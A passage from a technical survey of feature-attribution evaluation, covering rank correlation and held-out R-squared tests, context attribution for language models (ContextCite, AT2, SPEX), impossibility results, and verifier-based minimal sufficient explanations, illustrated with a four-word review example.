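$$\text{LDS}(\phi) = \rho\Bigl(\bigl\{s(z^{(j)})\bigr\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \Bigl\{\sum_i \phi_i z_i^{(j)}\Bigr\}_{j=1}^{m}\Bigr),$$

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 1 means that the summed attributions put the masks in exactly the right order.

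Held-out R-squared compares the values themselves. With g(z) for the predicted score and s̄ for the average actual score over the test masks,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \bigl(s(z^{(j)}) - g(z^{(j)})\bigr)^2}{\sum_j \bigl(s(z^{(j)}) - \bar{s}\bigr)^2}.$$

Perfect predictions give 1, and guessing the average every time gives 0. Worse predictions give negative values, with no lower limit.

Computing R-squared requires an intercept, which attributions don't always include. One convention starts from the full input's score and subtracts the attributions of the removed features, as infidelity does. Another starts from the empty input's score and adds the attributions of the kept features. The two agree for Shapley values, which sum to the difference between the full and empty inputs' scores. For the leave-one-out vector on the review, the first convention gives an R-squared of −0.10 and the second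 gives −2.31.

The table uses the first convention, except for the best additive fit, which has a free intercept. It weights all 16 masks of the review equally and holds none out. The variance of the actual scores is 14.5.

| Attributions | Intercept | Mean squared error | R-squared | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best additive fit (4, 4, 3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Shapley values (4, 4, 3, 1) | 0 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
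| Leave-one-out values (0, 0, 3, 1) | 8 | 16 | −0.10 | 0.61 |
| Doubled Shapley values (8, 8, 6, 2) | −12 | 78.5 | −4.41 | 0.84 |

The errors of 8, 16 and 78.5 are the infidelities these vectors had under the same masks. R-squared here is 1 − (infidelity / 14.5), so the two tests differ only in scaling and in whether the researcher holds masks out. The scaling makes R-squared easier to compare across models.

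LDS doesn't measure errors in scale or offset. The best fit and the Shapley values have the same attributions and differ only in the intercept, so they get the same LDS, even though the best fit has half the squared error. Doubling the Shapley values doesn't change their LDS either. The leave-one-out vector has a fairly high LDS of 0.61, even though its predictions are less accurate than always predicting the average score. LDS is also the same whether the score is a probability or a logit, since both put the masks in the same order.

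Subtracting 1 from every Shapley value, which did not affect the fixed-size faithfulness correlation, lowers LDS from 0.84 to 0.78 because uniform masks keep different numbers of words. A high LDS is enough for identifying which removals would hurt the score most, but reading the attributions as points requires a high R-squared.

### Surrogates for language models

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, applied this approach to language models that answer from supplied documents. They wanted to find which sentences in the documents led the model to make a given statement. They treated each sentence as a feature, removed features by deleting them, and used the probability that the model generates the same statement as the score.

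Their method, ContextCite, fits an additive surrogate to the logits of these probabilities under uniform masks. It uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many to exactly zero. LASSO suits the problem because usually only a few sentences matter to any one statement, and it can fit the surrogate with fewer masks than features. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and ContextCite used 32 masks. Two sentences accounted for most of the response. Removing both had nearly the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so an additive surrogate worked well.

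The evaluation of ContextCite used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets and two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. TyDi QA asks questions about whole Wikipedia articles, HotpotQA asks questions that require several documents, and CNN DailyMail has news articles to summarise. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out values, attention weights, gradients and text similarity, and using more masks (up to 256) could improve it. Average attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

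The main cost is that every new statement needs its own masks and its own surrogate. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tried to learn a single surrogate that works for all inputs. Transformers have many attention heads, each with its own set of attention weights, and some are more informative than others. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient θ for each head h in each layer ℓ, and computes the attribution of source i as

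$$\phi_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i),$$

where a is the attention that the head gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the statement.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model (2,000 examples with 32 masks each). A new input then needs no masks, and on Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 took less than half the time of a single run. Fitting a separate surrogate to every input would take as many runs as the training after about 2,000 inputs with 32 masks each, or about 250 inputs with 256 masks each.

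This test is harder than ContextCite's, because AT2 is fitted without the test masks or the effect of any mask on the test input. On 400 examples from each of six datasets, its LDS was comparable to that of surrogates fitted to each input with many masks. Two of the datasets were used to test a reasoning model, whose own written reasoning was included among the sources. AT2 did almost as well when trained on a general dataset as when trained on examples from the task itself. It also did well on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly, so the attention weights contained the information but averaging hid it.

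AT2's good results apply only to order and relative size. Its training maximises the correlation between predictions and logits, and that correlation stays the same if all the attributions double. To forecast actual scores with AT2, one would first have to rescale its output.

### Interactions and the additive ceiling

No additive surrogate can get an R-squared above 0.72 on the review, however many masks it uses. To see why, let χ_i be −1 when word i is present and +1 when it is missing. The score then becomes

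$$s = 8 - 2\chi_A - 2\chi_B - 1.5\chi_C - 0.5\chi_D - 2\chi_A\chi_B.$$

Under uniform masks these terms are uncorrelated, and each adds the square of its coefficient to the variance, for a total of 4 + 4 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 4 = 14.5. An additive surrogate can match the first four terms, which account for 10.5 of the 14.5, or 72%. The other 4 comes from the interaction between A and B, which no sum of separate effects can reproduce. Adding one term for the pair would make the surrogate exact.

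*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this expansion, the Fourier transform of the score, to explain language models. In one of its examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive attributions, even though the praise comes from the two words together.

The difficulty is the number of possible terms. A text of 1,000 words has about half a million pairs and 166 million triples, so a regression on all of them is impractical. SPEX relies on an observation that only a few terms are large, and finds them in four steps:

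1. Choose masks in structured families, so that a transform of the scores sorts the terms into a small number of bins. Each bin holds the sum of many terms, but usually at most one of them is large.
2. Repeat each family with certain features switched. This flips the sign of a large term in a pattern that depends on which features it contains.
3. Read the pattern with an error-correcting code, which tolerates some noise in the scores.
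4. Subtract the terms found so far and search the bins again.

Kang and colleagues measured R-squared on 10,000 random test masks per input. They used 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, and 100 examples each from HotpotQA and DROP with Llama-3.2-3B. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. SPEX used about 16,000 to 43,000 training masks, depending on input length. The table compares SPEX with Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features with equal weight. Banzhaf values therefore give the best additive fit under uniform masks. The last column shows Shapley values estimated with Kernel SHAP.

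| Inputs | SPEX | Banzhaf values | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

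The short HotpotQA inputs give the clearest evidence of a limit on how well an additive fit can predict. An input of at most 15 sentences has at most 32,768 possible masks, and the additive fit was trained on enough masks to cover a large part of them. More data could hardly have raised its score of 0.38, while SPEX reached 0.87. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one document, so it makes sense that single sentences explain little. SPEX's advantage was smaller on long inputs and nearly disappeared on the longer DROP paragraphs.

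Even exact Shapley values can get negative scores like these, so the scores don't necessarily indicate a mistake. Suppose a classifier gives 8 points if a review contains any of four synonyms, and a review contains all four. Each synonym has a Shapley value of 2. A typical uniform mask keeps two of them, so the predicted score is 4, but the actual score is still 8. Only one mask in 16 removes all four words, so the actual score varies little. The prediction errors are large relative to that variance, which makes the R-squared −3.27. The best additive fit gives each word 1 point, with an intercept of 5.5, and has an R-squared of 0.27.

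Kang and colleagues give the same general reason, that Shapley values are guaranteed to add up to the right total for the full input but may not predict accurately for other inputs. Some of the −17.31 may also be estimation error, because Kernel SHAP favours masks that keep nearly all or nearly none of the words, while almost every uniformly sampled mask on a long review keeps about half.

SPEX can also suggest why a model made a mistake. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and the model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was answering the familiar version of the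 puzzle, which is plausible, though the interaction alone doesn't prove it.

Tens of thousands of runs per explanation is too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes equally accurate predictions with about a tenth as many runs. Butler and colleagues noticed that large interactions usually come with large terms for their parts: if three words matter together, some pairs of them usually matter too. Gradient-boosted trees, which are sequences of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, learn such functions well. ProxySPEX fits these trees to uniform masks, converts them into Fourier terms, and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough in the two tasks where Butler and colleagues checked.

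The ProxySPEX paper measured R-squared on 1,000 test masks per input, with training budgets of 2, 4, 6 or 8 times n log₂ n masks for n features. A 256-word review would therefore need between 4,096 and 16,384 training masks. The tests used four models and drew on film reviews, HotpotQA, DROP, and captioned photographs from MS-COCO. The additive baseline was LASSO rather than Shapley values, which had already scored below zero. LASSO levelled off as the budget grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving and finished roughly 15% to 25% ahead on average. The original SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets, so allowing interactions helps only if there are enough masks to find them.

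### When the model already knows the answer

Documents can support an answer that the model would have given without them. To study this, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, controlled what the models had learned by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They then paired each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions with six passages as context, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents not used in fine-tuning.

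After fine-tuning, ContextCite and two other methods based on the probability of the response gave the passages lower attributions. The order of the passages changed too. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was between 0.34 and 0.56 for the four methods tested, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top ranks. Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to label each passage as new or already learned. The best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

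They conclude that the attributions are unfaithful when the context overlaps with the model's knowledge. Whether that is right depends on what the attributions are supposed to mean. In their work on ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds the sources that support it. If a model remembers a fact, deleting the passage that states it has less effect, so a lower contributive attribution is correct. The memory acts as a backup for the passage, like a synonym in the review, except that masking the input can't remove it.

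A system that discards passages with low attributions could still throw away the evidence a reader needs to check the answer. Held-out prediction can't reveal this problem, because every test mask leaves the model's memory intact.

Trinh and colleagues also argue that LDS favours methods built on the same kind of masks. Their results include these LDS values:

| Method | Llama-3-8B: TyDi QA | HotpotQA | CNN DailyMail | Qwen3-32B: TyDi QA | HotpotQA | CNN DailyMail |
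|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

ContextCite, which fits an additive surrogate to random masks, has the highest LDS throughout. AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out values, was better on Qwen3-8B at finding the single passage whose removal most lowers the log-probability of the response. On TyDi QA, removing AttriBoT's first choice lowered it by 99.75, compared with 61.66 for ContextCite's. Both advantages are fair, since each method does best on the interventions it was designed to predict. But a high LDS is evidence that a method can predict the effect of randomly removing about half the context, which few users will do.

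### Guarantees for single deletions

A held-out test shows how accurate a set of attributions was on one input, but it would be better to have a guarantee of accuracy in advance. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, point out that surrogates offer no such guarantee and can fail when parts of the context interact. They prove an accuracy guarantee for leave-one-out values.

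Computing these values directly takes one run per token, so a long prompt needs many runs. Liaw and colleagues replace the on-off mask with a continuous one that can reduce each token's influence gradually. They then expand the score as a Taylor series in the mask values. A single gradient calculation gives all the first-order terms exactly. For the higher-order terms, the algorithm changes many mask values at once in random directions and estimates each token's share from the results. Finally, it removes the few tokens with the most uncertain estimates one at a time and measures each effect directly.

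The number of calls needed for an error of about ε grows as

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon},$$

and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. Each call costs more than an ordinary run, however, because it also computes derivatives. The guarantee requires the score to be stable, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, and not every way of building the dials satisfies this. Experiments with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, were consistent with stability.

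The guarantee covers only single deletions. On the review, a perfect version of the algorithm would return (0, 0, 3, 1), the vector with an R-squared of −0.10 over uniform masks.

### The impossibility theorem

Some users want to know what would happen if a feature changed slightly. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may ask whether a watermark affects a model's reading of an X-ray. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a large family of methods can do no better than guessing on such questions.

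The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- Completeness: this is the sum property, with the baseline score averaged over a baseline distribution of inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution is the one it would get from its own function alone.

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both.

Suppose a loan model adds up one function for each feature. The applicant's income is 5, in some unit, and the baseline is a single applicant with an income of 0. The function for income is 3 at 5 and 0 at 0, so any attribution method that satisfies linearity and completeness must give income an attribution of 3 − 0 = 3. The attribution is 3 whether the function is rising or falling at 5. Two models can also behave identically near 5 and have different attributions because they differ at 0.

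Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a general result by treating the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user looks at the attributions and decides between two descriptions of the model, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing the second when that is true, each in the worst case over all the models that fit the description. For any rule the user might apply to the attributions,

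$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1.$$

A coin toss that ignores the model already achieves a sum of 1.

The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must contain functions that behave in the specified way near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption. If the user knows the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply, and most attribution methods give correct results.

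The result doesn't contradict the good scores in held-out tests because it concerns the worst case over many possible models, while a held-out test checks one vector against one model. The theorem also concerns small changes to a feature, so it doesn't apply to the four-word review, where each word is either present or absent. Attributions that predict the effect of removing a feature may still not reliably predict the effect of changing it slightly.

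A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They considered models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1 and for a certain range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case, both for predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and for predicting whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on the image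 datasets.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, a user can try n random values within a distance δ and see whether the output ever changes noticeably. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, and the user is looking for changes of at least ε, this test has perfect specificity and

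$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{n}.$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 0.92. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, a sensitivity above 0.9 takes about 20,000 queries, roughly as many as SPEX uses to explain an input of medium length.

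## Testing whether an explanation names more than it needs

A test of minimality first needs a standard for what a rationale must achieve, because a rationale is too long only if a shorter one would also meet that standard. For the four-word review, one natural standard is that the rationale alone keeps the label positive, which requires a score of at least 4. The sets that LENS lists, {A}, {B} and {C, D}, meet this standard, and removing any word from them would make them fail. {A, B} also meets it but names more than it needs, since either word is enough alone.

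Changing the standard changes which sets are minimal:

| Score the rationale must reach alone | Passing sets with no word to spare |
|---|---|
| 3 | {A}, {B}, {C} |
| 4 | {A}, {B}, {C, D} |
| 5 to 8 | {A}, {B} |
| 9 | {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C}, {B, D} |
| 10 or 11 | {A, C}, {B, C} |
| 12 | {A, C, D}, {B, C, D} |

Feature D belongs to at least one minimal set when the threshold is 4, to none when it is 5, and to every minimal set when it is 12. A claim that an explanation is minimal therefore means little unless the threshold and the replacement rule are given.

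### Subset-minimal and cardinality-minimal sets

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, separate two meanings of "minimal". A passing set is subset-minimal if no smaller part of it passes. It is cardinality-minimal if no passing set has fewer members. At the threshold of 4, {C, D} is subset-minimal because C alone scores 3 and D alone scores 1, but it isn't cardinality-minimal because {A} passes with one word. Every cardinality-minimal set is also subset-minimal.

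A minimality test has to remove words from the rationale on its own, not from the full review. Suppose a review contains two words, A and B, and either is enough for the model's prediction. The rationale {A} is then as short as a passing rationale can be. But removing A from the full review doesn't change the prediction, because B is still there, so that test would wrongly suggest that A is unnecessary. The same point matters for minimal circuits.

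### Greedy deletion with a verifier

Much of the work on minimality uses the strictest version of sufficiency, usually limiting the other features to values within a distance ε of the original input. To check it, researchers use a neural network verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. Greedy deletion then works as follows:

1. Start with a set S that contains every feature.
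2. Take the next feature and ask the verifier whether the label could change if this feature and all those already dropped varied together.
3. If the verifier proves that it couldn't, drop the feature from S. Otherwise keep it.
4. Stop after testing every feature once.

One pass is enough because dropping a feature lets more features vary, so any feature that had to stay earlier would still have to stay later. The final set is therefore subset-minimal.

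On the review, testing in the order A, B, C, D drops A (the remaining words score 12) and then B (the remaining words score 4). Neither C nor D can then be dropped, so the procedure ends at {C, D}. The order D, C, B, A ends at {A}. Of the 24 possible orders, 20 end at a single word. The other four, which test both A and B before C and D, end at {C, D}.

Greedy deletion has to keep a feature if the verifier runs out of time checking it, which often happens on large networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives an example with nine features. The verifier proves that features 1 to 5 and 8 can be deleted, and finds a counterexample for feature 6, meaning an input on which the label changes. It times out on 7 and 9, so the explanation is {6, 7, 9}, although 7 and 9 may be unnecessary.

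Their alternative marks a timed-out feature as unknown and lets it go on varying. In the example, this produces counterexamples for features 6, 8 and 9 and leaves 7 unknown. The new explanation has four features and isn't subset-minimal, since the first run had already proved that {6, 7, 9} is enough. But readers can concentrate on the features with counterexamples. For one handwritten digit and a network with about 230,000 activation units, the standard explanation covered a large part of the image. The pixels with counterexamples covered a small part and suggested how the digit could turn into another.

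### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use only the model's scores, without a verifier. Their standard is that the rationale alone reaches a threshold τ when average values replace everything else. The search has three steps:

1. From the full input, remove whichever feature's removal leaves the highest score, and repeat until nothing is left.
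2. Put features back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the score reaches τ. The result is one sufficient input subset.
3. Mask that subset and search the remaining features, until they no longer pass by themselves.

On the review with τ = 4 and deletion instead of average values, the first step can remove A, D, C and B in that order. Putting B back gives a score of 8, so the first subset is {B}. The next two searches find {A} and {C, D}, which completes the list of minimal sets.

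With τ = 11, the first subset is {B, C}. Only A and D remain, which together score 9, so the search stops without finding {A, C}. The subsets can't share members, which keeps the list short but can leave out alternatives.

The first step continues to the end because a score can fall below the threshold and recover. If the review also contained E, the word that subtracts 3 points, {C, D, E} would score below the threshold, but removing E would bring the score back to 4. For the same reason, Carter and colleagues guarantee only that no single member of a subset can be removed without the score falling below the threshold, which is slightly weaker than subset-minimality. Finding the first subset in a text of 1,000 words also takes about half a million runs of the model, although many of them can run in parallel.

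In tests on beer reviews, rationales from LIME and integrated gradients that were as long as the sufficient input subsets often failed to reach the threshold. Extending them until they passed made them much longer than the subsets. This comparison favours sufficient input subsets, which are designed to reach the threshold, but an experiment on DNA gives more independent support. Across 422 datasets, each with its own network, the subsets matched the known binding patterns of proteins more closely than the other rationales did. The subsets also depended on the model, since those found for one network were usually insufficient for another with similar performance.

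### Abstraction and refinement

A set of features that passes when the others take average values may still fail when they vary freely. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked this with a verifier on 100 images from each of three datasets. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, only 25% of the sets from Anchors and 22% of the sufficient input subsets were provably sufficient. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 3% and 0%. Neither method is designed to meet this strict standard, so these results don't show that either fails at its intended task.

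Their own method speeds up greedy deletion by verifying a smaller network. It merges neurons that behave alike and tracks the possible error, so the small network outputs a range guaranteed to contain the original network's output. A proof on the small network therefore holds for the original. If the proof fails, the method looks for a counterexample and tests it on the original network. If the label changes there too, the feature stays. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

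A toy network with three input features illustrates the process. The network predicts class 2, and the question is whether feature 3 alone is enough to guarantee that prediction. With three neurons merged into one, the output for class 1 lies between 4 and 28 and the output for class 2 between 17 and 59. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether feature 3 is enough. With only two of the neurons merged, the ranges narrow to 8–22 and 37–55. The output for class 2 is now always higher, which proves that feature 3 is enough.

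| Images | Mean size at the time limit: standard | With abstraction | Mean time to finish: standard | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (limit 100 s) | 408.7 | 204.4 | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 (limit 1,000 s) | 448.7 | 308.2 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB traffic signs (limit 10,000 s) | 502.4 | 230.6 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

Without a time limit, both versions end at the same set, so the smaller sizes come from one version being faster. Even so, 204 pixels is about a quarter of an MNIST image, and explaining a traffic sign image takes nearly three hours. *FAME* (2026) also speeds up the early part of the search, then uses VeriX+, an existing verifier-based tool, to make the result minimal.

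### Why the smallest set is hard to find

All these searches only guarantee a set from which no feature can be removed without making it insufficient. Finding the smallest set is harder because it combines two searches, one over sets of at most k features and another over all allowed values of the remaining features to check that the label stays the same.

The class NP contains problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Here, checking a proposed explanation is itself hard, because the check covers every allowed value of the omitted features. Problems of this "there is ... such that for all ..." form make up the class $\Sigma_2^P$. Even with a verifier that answered instantly, the number of checks would still grow exponentially in the worst case, under standard assumptions. With 30 features there are about a billion sets to consider, while greedy deletion needs 30 checks.

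Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, prove that finding the smallest sufficient set for a neural network under the strict standard is among the hardest problems in $\Sigma_2^P$. If the omitted features are given one fixed replacement, checking a set takes a single run of the model, but finding the smallest set is still as hard as any problem in NP. Under the strict standard with n features, even guaranteeing a set within a factor of nearly √n of the smallest is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard in the worst case.

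*Unifying Formal Explanations* describes a different problem with the probabilistic standard. Fixing one more feature can lower the chance that the label stays the same, so a set that passes can be part of a larger set that fails. A single pass of greedy deletion therefore no longer guarantees a subset-minimal result, and finding one is NP-hard even for a decision tree. Bassan, Huang and Katz show that greedy deletion works again for explanations of a model's behaviour averaged over many inputs, because fixing another feature can't lower the average chance that the label stays the same.

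### Additive models with and without interactions

A model that adds up a separate function of each feature escapes the $\Sigma_2^P$ problem. Let Δ_i be the largest fall in the score that changing feature i can cause, and let m be the distance from the score to the decision threshold. The features can vary independently, so a set S keeps the label if and only if

$$\sum_{i \notin S} \Delta_i \leq m.$$

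Dropping features in order of increasing Δ_i removes as many as possible, because swapping any dropped feature for one with a larger Δ_i would use up more of m.

Suppose the review classifier were additive, with 4 points for A, 4 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D. The score is 12 and the threshold is 4, so m is 8. Dropping D, C and A removes exactly 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 points and leaves {B}. In the real classifier, where A and B are substitutes, the same rule would use the leave-one-out values, so A and B would be dropped first. That would leave {C, D}, which is twice the size of the smallest set.

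Bassan and colleagues apply this idea in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, where each function is a small neural network. Their algorithm uses a verifier to narrow the bounds on each Δ_i until it can sort the features. It then uses binary search to find where to cut the list. They compared it with greedy deletion in an order based on how sensitive the model is to each feature:

| Data | Smallest set: mean size | Time | Greedy deletion: mean size | Time |
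|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.00 | 36 s | 16.27 | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.76 | 133 s | 3.82 | 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.59 | 318 s | 9.45 | 250 s |

The new algorithm was slower on HELOC, and on the credit data its sets were hardly smaller. When Bassan and colleagues replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the HELOC sets shrank to 3.04 features and took 7 seconds to find. But only 25% of these sets were provably sufficient. They were smaller partly because sampling had missed inputs that change the label.

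Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard again for additive models with feature interactions, where each term combines a small, fixed number of features. They also found two ways around this.

One approach is to require a stronger form of sufficiency, in which an omitted feature can take a different value in each term of the score. Suppose two terms share an omitted feature. When that feature is 0, the terms are −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they are 3 and −2. The total is always 1, so the feature can safely be omitted. Under the stronger standard, both terms can be −2 at once, for a total of −4, so the set of features without it fails. A set that passes the stronger test always passes the ordinary one, but it may be larger than necessary.

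The other way is to use a model with few interactions. Features that interact, directly or through a chain of others, form a group, which the method treats as one term. If the groups are small, the method can find the smallest ordinary sufficient set.

The table shows some results for models with pairwise terms. Sizes are percentages of all features, and the greedy method again orders features by sensitivity.

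| Data | All pairs, strong standard | All pairs, greedy | Few pairs, smallest set | Few pairs, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 38.4% in 910 s | 77.5% in 3,600 s | 21.1% in 710 s | 62.3% in 3,216 s |
| German credit | 64.9% in 137 s | 73.9% in 3,570 s | 31.3% in 216 s | 54.8% in 1,620 s |
| COMPAS | 50.6% in 26 s | 39.9% in 1,806 s | 19.7% in 40 s | 23.7% in 168 s |
| California housing | 19.7% in 72 s | 16.0% in 18 s | 15.7% in 50 s | 15.8% in 10 s |

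Compared with two versions of greedy deletion on nine datasets, the strong standard gave the smallest sets on four and was fastest on eight. On sparse models, which have few interactions, the new method gave the smallest sets on all nine datasets, as the theory guarantees, and was fastest on seven. However, greedy deletion also found smaller sets for the sparse models, so some of the improvement between the two halves of the table comes from the change of model.

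Average size also depends on ε. If no allowed change can flip the label, the empty set passes and counts as size 0. On the breast cancer data, which has 30 features, the smallest sets for the sparse model averaged 1.6% of the features, or about half a feature, so at least half of the sets must have been empty. *FAME* avoids this by averaging only over inputs where some allowed change can flip the label.

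### Networks trained to give short reasons

Another approach is to train the network to output a short rationale along with its answer. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur add a second output that gives every feature a value between 0 and 1, and the rationale contains the features at 0.5 or above. During training, the network also classifies a copy of the input in which the features outside the rationale are changed. The loss has three terms, which penalize wrong answers, answers that change on the altered copy, and larger rationales.

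After training, producing a rationale takes only one run of the network. On MNIST, the rationale contained 1.42% of the pixels, about 11 of 784, and in 99.3% of cases a search found no change to the other pixels that altered the network's answer. Sufficient input subsets for an ordinary network contained 2.35% of the pixels and passed the same sufficiency test in 98.1% of cases. On ImageNet, the new rationales were smaller than those from Anchors (0.46% of the image against 20.3%) but passed the test less often (80.9% of cases against 88.9%). The network also lost 4.7 points of accuracy on ImageNet.

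These success rates come from searches that found no counterexample, which is much weaker evidence than a proof that none exists. Anchors passed the same kind of search on 97.5% of digits, while *Explaining, Fast and Slow* could verify only 25% of its digit rationales, although the experiments used different networks.

The size of the rationales depended heavily on what replaced the other pixels during training. With random values, the rationales shrank to 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, and with black pixels they grew to 23.69%. Five pixels is little evidence for recognising a digit, so the network may be encoding its answer in their positions, as in Jethani and colleagues' one-pixel example. The reported tests don't rule this out, since the same network chooses the pixels and reads them.

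### Counting features, entropy and size curves

An attribution vector scores every feature without marking which ones belong to the explanation, so researchers use looser measures of its length. The simplest is the number of nonzero attributions, which is two for the leave-one-out vector (0, 0, 3, 1) and four for the Shapley vector (4, 4, 3, 1). Estimated attributions are rarely exactly zero, though, so the count needs a cut-off. With a cut-off of 2, the counts fall to one for the leave-one-out vector and three for the Shapley vector.

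Bhatt and colleagues use entropy to avoid a cut-off. They convert the sizes of the attributions into shares and compute

$$\text{complexity}(\phi) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}.$$

The entropy is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and ln d when all d features have equal amounts. The leave-one-out shares are 0, 0, 0.75 and 0.25, which gives 0.56 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The Shapley vector gives 1.29, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four words. The leave-one-out vector is much simpler by this measure, but it predicts worse, with an R-squared over all masks of −0.10 against the Shapley vector's 0.45. Its entropy is low because it gives zero attribution to the two words that account for most of the score. The useless vector (0, 0, 0, 12) has an even lower entropy of 0.

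Combining simple explanations can produce a complex one. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which both have an entropy of 0. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest entropy possible for two features.

Entropy also depends on what counts as one feature. Suppose we treat A and B as a single feature, "praise word", which a mask keeps or removes as a whole. The leave-one-out and Shapley vectors are then both (8, 3, 1), with an entropy of 0.82. Grouping the two words raises the entropy of one explanation, lowers that of the other and makes the two explanations agree. Set size also depends on what counts as one feature, so we can't compare a rationale of five image patches with one of 200 pixels by counting their features.

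Plotting an explanation's quality against its size shows the result at every size, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a threshold in advance. The insertion curve is one such plot. For the review, it is flat where the Shapley ranking puts a synonym second. The measured size still depends on how the researcher groups features.

A hidden threshold can also shape such a curve. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, weakening the penalty on size made the rationales larger and more often sufficient, but their size levelled off at 50% of the image. Bassan, Eliav and Gur attribute this to the threshold of 0.5 for including a pixel. With almost no penalty, training barely changes the explanation output from its random initial values, so about half the pixels stay above the threshold.

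### Several minimal sets and formal feature attribution

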